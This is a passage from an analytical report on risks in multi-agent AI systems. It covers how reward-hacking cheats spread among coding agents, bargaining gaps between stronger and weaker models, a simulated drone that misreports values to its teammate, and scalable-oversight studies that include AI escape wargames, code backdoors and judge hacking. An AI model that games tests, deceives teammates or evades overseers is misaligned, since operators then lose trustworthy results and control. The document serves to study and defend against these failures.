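The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that a submission was labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 out of 68 did. Being in a team therefore had little to do with the first cheats. The agents seem to have treated a description of how the system graded work as permission to break the rule. An operator could easily write such a sentence without realising that it weakens a ban elsewhere in the prompt.

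Teammates mattered once an agent could see that one of them had cheated. In these teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on, and so have both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. Vaid ruled this out by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1.

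Cheats seem to spread both because they show that cheating is tolerated and because they show how to do it. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted", which suggests that apparent permission influenced them. But most still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", perhaps because it was the only code they had seen that passed every test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway.

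The habit partly carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, although the record was empty again. The figure was 32 per cent for agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. A fresh agent given only the previous agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time, close to the 32 per cent baseline. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent's conversation history, and an operator could remove much of the effect by starting a new copy.

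### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

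The planted agent can't have caused most of the early cheating, because only six of the 191 agents (about 3 per cent) could see its work in the first round, yet 11 per cent cheated. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail can also encourage cheating. In that experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, whereas none did in a team of the same size with an empty record. Whether cheating spreads evidently also depends on the task, since on a second problem no other agent in the networks cheated, although they too had a planted cheater.

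When the honest agents warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. In small teams, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

None of Vaid's live teams mixed models. The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the later ones showed other models a planted record. The experiments isolate the effect of what an agent sees, with its model held constant, so they don't measure the effect of a capability gap. Models still responded very differently to the planted records. Every OpenAI model and both of the small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only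 one Anthropic model, and owns part of a start-up that simulates companies with AI agents.

Cheating can also pass from weaker agents to stronger ones. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents in ways that encouraged cheating and found that even small open models could induce stronger closed models to cheat. Claude's resistance may not be general. Vaid notes that in this study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the version and the setting.

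### Checking agents one at a time

Suppose an operator certifies agents by testing each one alone, and accepts a cheating rate of up to 10 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass with its 7 per cent. If its agents cheated independently at that rate, at least one would cheat in 25 per cent of teams of 4 and 69 per cent of teams of 16. The real shares would be lower, because agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so the cheating would be concentrated in fewer teams. But if the system accepts one agent's cheat and shows it to the whole team, nearly all the others may cheat too. The individual test is therefore accurate for each agent but badly underestimates cheating in a team, and the error grows with the size of the team.

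Checking agents separately can also favour the wrong model. With no cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17 per cent. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's to 58. GPT-4.1 is therefore the better choice for agents that do separate jobs, but GPT-5.6 Terra is probably better for a team with a shared record.

The mix of agents can determine whether cheating spreads or dies out. Suppose six agents see each accepted cheat, and seeing it raises an agent's chance of cheating by d. One cheat then leads to 6d more on average, and cheating spreads if 6d is more than 1. If a share s of the population is immune and never cheats, the average falls to 6d(1 − s). For GPT-4.1, d is 0.77, so cheating dies out only if more than 78 per cent of the population is immune. For GPT-5.6 Terra, d is 0.41 and the threshold is 59 per cent.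 These figures are rough because they assume that no agent sees more than one cheat and that the system accepts every cheat. But they show why cheating may start to spread when a few immune agents leave, even though every remaining agent has passed its test.

An operator can find this out without testing every possible mix. Vaid's method of planting a cheat in the record measures d for one model at a time. A similar test for the simulated town would place each model next to an arsonist and see whether it retaliates, copies the behavior or does neither. Such tests would miss problems that arise only from longer chains of influence, but they take far less work than running hundreds of towns.

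The operator also has to control what agents see after a check. If a reviewer rejects a cheat but leaves it in the shared record, the product is protected, but other agents may still copy the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests removing rejected cheats from the record, though he has not tested whether removal works. Correcting the record after a cheat has been accepted is less effective. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

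## A market where strong and weak agents bargain

A stronger agent can leave other people worse off by bargaining better. This breaks no rule, so it is harder for an operator to spot than cheating or arson. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this in December 2025, in which the company's employees let its models buy and sell their belongings for them. The test isolates the effect of capability better than the experiments with towns and teams do, because both models came from one developer and acted for the same people on the same instructions.

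### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting their owners.

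Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants did not know which market was real until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

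People got Opus or Haiku at random, so many had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each. The quality of a person's belongings can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both markets. The two models may still differ in disposition as well as capability, for example if Haiku is more eager to please.

### What the stronger model gained

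The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
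| Price when selling the same item | +2.68 dollars | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −2.45 dollars | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The mean price was 20.05 dollars, so each of the two price effects is about an eighth of that. In the real market, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that volume, someone with Haiku would lose about 14 dollars through worse prices.

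Two extra deals is a large effect, since the average person in the real market took part in 5.4. It is less clear that these deals made people better off. Each person listed about eight items, and a 6.6-point rise in the chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale. So most of the extra deals were probably purchases, and an agent can buy things its owner has no use for, as when one Opus agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had.

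Part of the Opus agents' price advantage may come from asking for more at the start. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for 60 dollars, attracted several bidders and sold it for 65. A Haiku agent offered the same ruby for 40 dollars and let a buyer talk it down to 35.

When Opus sold to Haiku, the mean price was 24.18 dollars, compared with 18.63 between Opus agents. This gap of 5.55 dollars overstates what a weaker buying agent costs, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. For the same item, having a weaker agent cost the buyer 2.45 dollars. Even that may be somewhat too high as a measure of bargaining skill, since Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, which would also benefit their owners.

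### Instructions and the choice of model

Some participants asked for a friendly negotiator and others for an aggressive one. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference shrank to about 1 dollar and was not significant.

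People chose their own instructions, so the comparison between instructions is weaker than the one between models. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times, varying both the models and the instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

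Some instructions can still affect how agents split a deal more than the model's capability does. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. The main prompts stated how much each round of delay reduced the value of a deal to each side. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, these numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experimental factors explained in how the two sides split the gains. The model's capability tier accounted for 8 per cent.

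An owner with a weak agent might therefore do better by telling it to be patient than by telling it to be tough. However, each agent in this experiment knew how long the other was willing to wait. In an open market, a patient agent would first have to convince the other side that it was patient.

### Why complaints would miss the disadvantage

Many marketplaces rely on customers to report bad treatment, but customers in Project Deal would have had little to report. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), people gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

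Anthropic showed these people their results from all four markets before they answered, but a customer in a real market sees only one result. In Anthropic's markets, one agent sold a broken bicycle for 38 dollars and another sold it to the same buyer for 65. A seller who saw only the first sale couldn't have known that another agent would get more.

People may have noticed a difference that the survey did not detect. If the true share of people who preferred the Opus results were 61 per cent, as in this sample, a survey of 28 would find a significant preference only about one time in six. The fairness ratings could also miss a difference if the scale ran from unfair to the buyer at one end to unfair to the seller at the other. A person with a weak agent would then rate purchases towards one end and sales towards the other, and the ratings would cancel out.

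Still, an operator who waited for complaints would have had almost nothing to act on. If 11 out of 28 people prefer the weaker agent's results even after seeing both, satisfaction is a poor guide to who is losing money. The ratings would look as reassuring in a mixed market as in a uniform one, where nobody has a weaker agent.

### Ways to detect it

The operator can instead compare the prices that different agents get, but this requires many deals. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and the Opus price was 3.64 dollars higher on average. The p-value of 0.011 implies that the price differences had a standard deviation of about 9 dollars. With that much variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap requires about 50 such pairs. The average person sold fewer than three items, so individuals could not have detected the gap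 from their own sales even if they had known both prices.

The comparison also has to involve similar goods. In the mixed markets, Haiku agents sold to Opus agents for an average of 18.84 dollars, slightly more than Opus agents got when selling to each other. These averages alone might lead an operator to think Haiku was the better seller, although it got less than Opus for the same item. The problem is smaller in markets for standard goods, such as office supplies, where many agents trade identical items. Even there, comparing agents with one another would not reveal anything that raises prices for all of them equally, as price-fixing can.

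Another option is to tell people which model represents them. This would have alerted the Haiku users in Project Deal, but a model's name or rank can be misleading when models come from different developers. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, got 61 per cent of the gains when it bought from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and only 21 per cent when it sold to Gemini. Customers could not have predicted this just from knowing that both were leading models. Telling customers how agents like theirs have done in the same role would be more useful.

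Disclosure also carries a risk, because an agent that knows its counterpart is weak might open with a more extreme offer. The operator could avoid this by telling only the weak agent's owner.

Reassigning agents at random is the clearest way to test whether a better agent gets its customer better prices. In an ordinary market, people who pay for a better agent may also have better goods or more experience, and these could explain the difference in prices. An operator that supplies the agents could upgrade a random group of customers for a week and compare their prices with everyone else's. Nobody would get a worse agent than they had paid for, though the other customers might face stronger opponents during the test.

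An operator could replay a sample of past negotiations in simulation to check whether a customer's agent would have done better with another model, without affecting real trades. Three of the four markets in Project Deal led to no real exchanges, and Project Swap replayed its trading floors with different models. Replaying negotiations requires access to the owners' instructions and to the models on both sides. A company running its own platform may have that access, but an operator of an open market probably would not.

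### Agents that exploit private information

The experiment on suppliers with private information in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* measures exploitation as

I = (p − c) / (m − c),

where p is the agreed price, c is the supplier's cost and m is the most that the purchaser can pay. If c is 70 and m is 150, for example, a price of 110 gives I = 0.5, an equal split.

When the supplier could see m, its share of the gains reached 0.56 in one version of the game and 0.68 in the other. This share did not rise steadily with the amount of information, since a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry slightly lowered it in one version and raised it in the other. Each setting had only about three runs, so *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* shows that such exploitation can happen but not how often it does.

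Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found no reliable advantage from private information in negotiations between AI agents. The researchers had two agents, both running Qwen3-235B, negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. In some settings, one agent received a ranked list of what the other cared about. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per setting and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

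When only the seller had this list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's smaller loss could be. The informed agents' written reasoning shows that they usually understood what the other side wanted, but sellers then tended to offer it without getting enough in return. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give up and what they wanted for it did not make the deals more efficient.

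The two studies may disagree because they gave agents different kinds of information. A supplier that knows the purchaser's limit can open with a high price, but a list of priorities helps only an agent that can plan trades across several terms and turns. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price. This fits the ruby example, where the agent that opened higher sold for more. A stronger model might make better use of a list of priorities, but neither study varied capability, so this is untested.

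An agent can also exploit an information advantage over its teammates. In another experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone could see the values and had to report them to the other. Its instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. Over eight trials, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, it reported that a cell worth 2 was worth 0 and that a cell worth 1 was worth 2. The other drone took the cell worth 1, which left the cell worth 2 for the first drone.

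The team scored 3 points in that round, the maximum possible. An operator who monitored only the total would have seen nothing wrong, just as the number of deals in a market does not show who got the better price. To detect the problem here, the operator has to compare reports with the true values.

Keeping information private is harder when agents write freely. In Project Deal, an Opus agent trying to buy a bicycle told the whole market it had up to 100 dollars to spend. It eventually paid 65 dollars. A rule that stops other agents from looking up a buyer's budget does little if the buyer's own agent reveals it, so the operator would also have to check what agents disclose about their owners.

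### Whether both sides still gain

Unequal skill is normal in markets. Some people haggle better than others or can afford a better lawyer, and the law does not usually cancel contracts for that reason. A voluntary deal can also benefit both sides even if one gains more. Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Liang and Xu tested this view fairly directly by pairing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations. All of them ended in a deal, and the total gains were as large as when each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The next table shows how the two sides divided the gains.

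| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 65% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 38% |

GPT-5-mini still gained from trading with the stronger model, but its share was 7 points smaller as a buyer and 10 points smaller as a seller than when it faced a copy of itself. The view that both sides gain is therefore right about this pair if the alternative is no deal, but the weaker side might still prefer to have a better agent.

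The view fails for agents that can't tell a good deal from a bad one. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with copies of themselves, at least one side accepted a loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6 per cent of those between mid-tier models and none of those between the strongest. Nearly all these losses involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, older models without built-in reasoning. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that some agents haggling over real consumer products went over their budgets.

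Both sides in Liang and Xu's experiment ran the same weak model, so a stronger opponent did not cause the losses, and matching agents by capability would not prevent them. A program that calculates each side's profit and blocks any deal that leaves one side with a loss would help. This check would not have helped the Haiku users in Project Deal much, because a deal can be profitable and still be worse than the one Opus would have got.

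Mutual gain also depends on whether agents know what their owners want, because even a skilful negotiator can leave both owners worse off if it trades for something its owner doesn't want. In Project Swap, agents ranked ten books for their owners after a five-minute chat. Their rankings agreed with the owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented.

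Gaps between agents differ from gaps in human skill mainly in how visible they are and how many deals they affect. People can usually find out if their lawyer is inexperienced, but the Haiku users did not know which model they had. When many people use the same model, its weakness affects all their deals, so a small disadvantage can add up to a large transfer from one group of customers to another.

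### Unequal access to agents

*Agentic Inequality* distinguishes three such disadvantages: having no agent, having a worse one, and having fewer. Project Deal measured only the effect of a worse agent, since every participant had one. The gap in real markets could be wider when a company with many good agents deals with someone who has none. It could also be narrower, because cheap agents might give ordinary customers help they could not previously afford with comparing offers and negotiating.

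The paper predicts that companies will charge more for agents that reason better or respond faster, but suggests that falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely available. Such an agent may be all anyone needs for tasks like filling in a form, but in bargaining the result also depends on the other side's agent. Haiku was good enough to represent people in the market, but its users still got worse prices.

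Giving everyone a better agent would barely change prices. In Project Deal, Opus raised the price by 2.68 dollars as a seller and lowered it by 2.45 dollars as a buyer, compared with Haiku. These effects nearly cancel when both agents are Opus, so the price would be only 0.23 dollars higher than between two Haiku agents. Each person has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but if everyone does, they benefit only from any additional worthwhile trades it finds.

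*Agentic Inequality* discusses "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to an AI agent of some minimum quality. This would help people who have no agent or one that accepts losses, but would leave a gap between the minimum and the best agents. A cap on the strongest agents would narrow that gap, though the paper warns it could hold back innovation. The paper also raises the possibility of a legal duty for agents to act only in their user's interest. This would address agents that secretly favour their maker, but would not help users whose agents act in their interest and are outmatched.

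Fixed prices protect weak agents without anyone having to measure capability. A weak buyer pays the same as a strong one for the same item from the same shop, though the strong buyer may still be better at finding a cheaper shop. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce doubts that online sellers with better agents would earn significantly more where prices are fixed. Fixed prices also prevent some deals that haggling would have produced, because sellers sometimes set the price too high. This loss is probably small for standard goods with many buyers. It is larger for things like a used bicycle, whose seller may have little idea what anyone will pay.

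## Weaker overseers and stronger agents

Fixed prices protect a weak buyer without anybody watching the seller. Most other rules need an overseer, and in a mixed population the same overseer may have to check agents weaker than itself and agents much stronger. Researchers call the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance that this oversight succeeds depends on the capability gap.

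### Ratings for overseers and agents

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an agent that is trying to defeat it. They rate both players with the Elo system, which chess players use to predict results. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the agent's rating is higher than the overseer's by a given gap, the overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

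Equal players each win half the time, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins once for every ten losses.

Suppose an overseer rated 1,200 has to check four agents.

| Agent's rating | Gap | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −200 | 76% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 9% |

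The overseer checks all four agents in the same way, but it is about eight times as likely to succeed against the weakest as against the strongest. An operator who tested it only on the two weaker agents would measure a success rate of 63 per cent, but its rate against the two stronger ones is 17 per cent. Fines would have to rise steeply to make up for this. In the earlier example of a fine, the chances of a half and a tenth correspond to gaps of 0 and about 380 points. Deterring an agent another 400 points stronger would take a fine about nine times as large as the one needed at 380 points.

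### General capability and skill at a task

These ratings measure skill at one particular task. An operator is more likely to know how capable a model is in general. As a measure of this, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that skill at a task, S, depends on general capability, g, in three stages:

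- S = S₁ if g is below g₁
- S = S₁ + m(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- S = S₂ if g is above g₂

Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general capability adds m points of skill. Below g₁, a player is too weak for a little extra capability to help, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, it is already as good as anyone can be, like an adult at noughts and crosses.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' skill followed the three stages, levelling off once the models found the winning strategy. Some weaker models fitted the pattern badly, perhaps because votes on Chatbot Arena reflect what people like as well as what models can do.

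For each oversight task, a model's skill as an overseer and its skill as the agent under oversight are both linear functions of its general capability, with slopes mO and mA. If an operator replaces its agents with ones that are 100 points more capable, the agents' skill rises by 100 × mA, and the overseer needs 100 × mA/mO more points of general capability to keep up. If mA is twice mO, the overseer has to improve twice as fast as the agents. If mA is zero, stronger agents are no harder to oversee than weaker ones, and a single overseer can serve a mixed population as well as a uniform one.

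### Results from four games

Up to fourteen models played both sides of four games:

- Debate: two agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer wins if it picks the correct one.
- Mafia: five villagers, who are the overseers, try to work out which of the six players is secretly working against them. They win if they vote that player out in time.
- Backdoor Code: an agent alters a program so that it gives a wrong answer in a rare case. The agent wins if the change works and the overseer passes the program as clean.
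- Wargames: in a story that covers five months, an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it, and a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated success when the agent is 400 points more capable in general. The estimate assumes that the operator can also use models of intermediate capability as overseers, and uses the number of them that works best.

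| Game | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable agent | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps the overseer | Little or none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps the overseer | Helps the agent, but less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps the overseer slightly | Helps the agent a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the overseer | Little or none | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, an overseer that acted at random would almost never win, so Debate's higher figure does not by itself show that it is much safer.

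In Debate and Wargames, an overseer did about as well against the strongest agents as against the weakest, so a mixed population would pose no special problem. The low estimate for Wargames probably reflects how hard the game is for a weak overseer rather than the agent's strength.

In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger agents gained much more than stronger overseers did, because the agents more often produced an altered program that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working change by a strong model than one by a weak model. Even the strongest agents won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10.0 per cent comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond the games that the models played.

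All four estimates have this weakness to some degree. The fourteen models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so no two were 400 points apart. They also come from several developers and differ in training as well as capability. To keep disposition the same, the researchers instructed every agent to work against its overseer, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. The success rates therefore apply to agents that are already trying to defeat oversight. How often oversight fails in practice also depends on how many agents try.

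### Oversight in steps

An overseer that cannot check a very strong agent might be able to check one slightly stronger than itself, which could then check a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each agent that passes its check becomes the overseer in the next step, and the procedure works only if every step succeeds.

Let G be the general gap, meaning how much more capable the final agent is than the first overseer. Let T be the task gap, meaning how far the agent's skill at the game exceeds the overseer's. Suppose that both lines have a slope of 1, so that a point of general capability always adds a point of skill. An agent with the same general capability as its overseer is G points less skilled than the final agent, so the task gap between equals is T − G. If the operator divides the climb into n equal steps, each agent is G/n points more capable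 than its overseer, and the task gap at every step is T − G + G/n. The chance that all n steps succeed is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((T − G + G/n)/400))]^n.

The next table works this out for a general gap of 500 and a task gap of 300.

| Steps | Task gap at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
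| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. After that, the chance at each step rises more slowly. Even for the smallest steps, the task gap never falls below −200, the gap between equals, so no step succeeds more than 76 per cent of the time, and each further step then lowers the chance that all of them succeed.

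If the two gaps are equal, extra steps never help. The gap between equals is then zero, so the overseer is the underdog at every step, however small. The formula gives the same result. If a = 10^(G/(400n)), then n steps succeed with probability 1/(1 + a)^n and a single step with probability 1/(1 + a^n). Multiplying out (1 + a)^n gives 1 + a^n plus other positive terms, so a single step is always more likely to succeed. With both gaps at 500, one step succeeds 5.3 per cent of the time and two steps 3.7 per cent.

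A larger general gap can make oversight easier if the task gap stays the same. With a general gap of 1,000 and a task gap of 300, the best plan has six steps and succeeds 76 per cent of the time. An agent with the same general capability as its overseer is 700 points behind the overseer at the task, which makes small steps very safe. An operator therefore can't choose the number of steps from general capability alone and has to measure how good models are at overseeing and at defeating oversight.

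A mixed population has an advantage here because it may already contain the models of intermediate capability that the steps require. But the operator has to be able to trust those models, and the calculation does not make clear how the operator would establish that a model is trustworthy. In the calculation, a step succeeds if the overseer wins, and the agent that has just lost while trying to cheat is then promoted to overseer. It makes more sense to treat each step as a test in which p is the chance that the overseer would notice a fault. The developer retrains the agent until it passes. If retraining leaves the fault in place and the tests are independent, an overseer that notices the fault 76 per cent of the time will still pass the agent within five attempts about three times in four.

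The calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but overseers from one developer may share blind spots, and an early mistake may corrupt the next overseer. If the two steps in the example each succeed 43 per cent of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anything from zero to 43 per cent, depending on how often their failures coincide. This range is far wider than the differences between one, two and three steps in the table, so an operator should not rely heavily on the exact optimal number of steps.

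Developers would also have to repeat the procedure for each new generation of agents. Engels and colleagues point out that small risks then add up. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half after seven rounds.

### One number for capability

The strongest model in these games was a version of GPT-4o, and most of the experiments took place in early 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor leading AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

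A more basic problem is that one rating may not describe how good a model is at oversight. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia. One player is the mafia member, a detective knows who that is, and a villager has to decide which of the two to believe. If p is the mafia member's chance of winning, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

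where m is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at telling them apart. With v fixed, this is the Elo formula in another form. But v varied enormously, and not in line with general capability. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly as the villager 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, managed 50.6 per cent, no better than guessing. An operator who chose its monitor by general capability could have picked the worst of the ten.

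The formula could also spare an operator a lot of testing. Ten models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways, but the formula predicts every result from three numbers per model. On combinations not used to fit it, its predictions had 77 per cent less error than always predicting an even chance. However, at least two of the three players in every game ran the same model, so Costa and Vicente did not test the formula on three different models.

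A judge's overall accuracy is not a sufficient guide either. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares AI judges under eight conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall but not the best at noticing omissions. The best and worst judges differed by 14 points under one condition and by 80 under another.

An agent's rating also depends on how much computing it uses. Suppose one copy of a model makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the best, while another copy makes only one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first copy wins ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a lead of exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives the same figure for the gain from independent attempts with every tenfold increase in computing. Two agents running the same model can therefore be as far apart in rating as the strongest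 agent and the overseer in the first table. An overseer could catch up by making more attempts itself, but only if it can tell which is best. That is easy when a program scores the attempts and much harder when the overseer must judge whether another agent is honest.

### The gap and the overseer's own ability

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the capability gap between overseer and agent matters once the overseer's ability is known. Two small models practised school mathematics and received a reward whenever an AI judge accepted their answers. The judge did not know the correct answers, so the models could also earn rewards by learning to write wrong answers that it would accept.

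The size gap between a judge and the model it judges does not seem to decide how long the judge keeps rejecting wrong answers. In one pair, the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the model (3 billion against 0.5 billion) and began to accept large numbers of wrong answers after about 26 training steps. In another, the judge had only 4.9 times as many (7 billion against 1.5 billion), but this did not happen until about 90 steps. A second comparison of this kind had a similar result.

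Changing the judge made much more difference than changing the model. After training, judges from the same family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99, 86 and 47 per cent of the smaller model's wrong answers, and 98, 78 and 54 per cent of the larger model's. This comparison comes close to isolating capability, because the judges differ mainly in size. Judges of similar size from different developers also varied widely, so size does not explain all of the difference.

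These results are consistent with the framework of Engels and colleagues, which allows for tasks in which the agent's capability matters little, as in Debate. But they suggest that an operator should measure how accurate an overseer is at the task before considering the capability gap between it and the agents. Wang tested only twelve combinations, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the model, so the study doesn't show what happens when the overseer is far weaker.

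*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes a limit on oversight that holds however capable the overseer is. Let V measure how much the records of violations differ from the records of proper conduct, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look the same. If half the cases are violations, an overseer that reads one record at a time can judge at most ½ + ½V of them correctly. Under the Elo formula, by contrast, an overseer with a high enough rating would almost always win.

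Most monitors fall well short of this limit, for reasons that seem to have little to do with capability. Xu asked nine AI models to judge whether a response had leaked another customer's data. In the cases where V was 1, a 20-line program judged every case correctly, while the models averaged 61 per cent. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 59 to 84 per cent. When a single record could not settle the matter, they did no better than chance. Giving them a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the two raised their accuracy to 90 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less instruction, but they would still need the second run.

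Stronger agents are not always harder to oversee. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews how various risks change with model size and finds that some grow while others shrink. In one of the studies, a highly reliable lie detector checked two Llama 3 models, and the rate of undetected deception fell from 34 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for the one with 405 billion.

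### Help for a weaker overseer

A weak overseer can get help from a strong model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems and a weaker one judged whether the solutions were correct. In some trials, the strong model only argued for its solution. In others, a second copy of it acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

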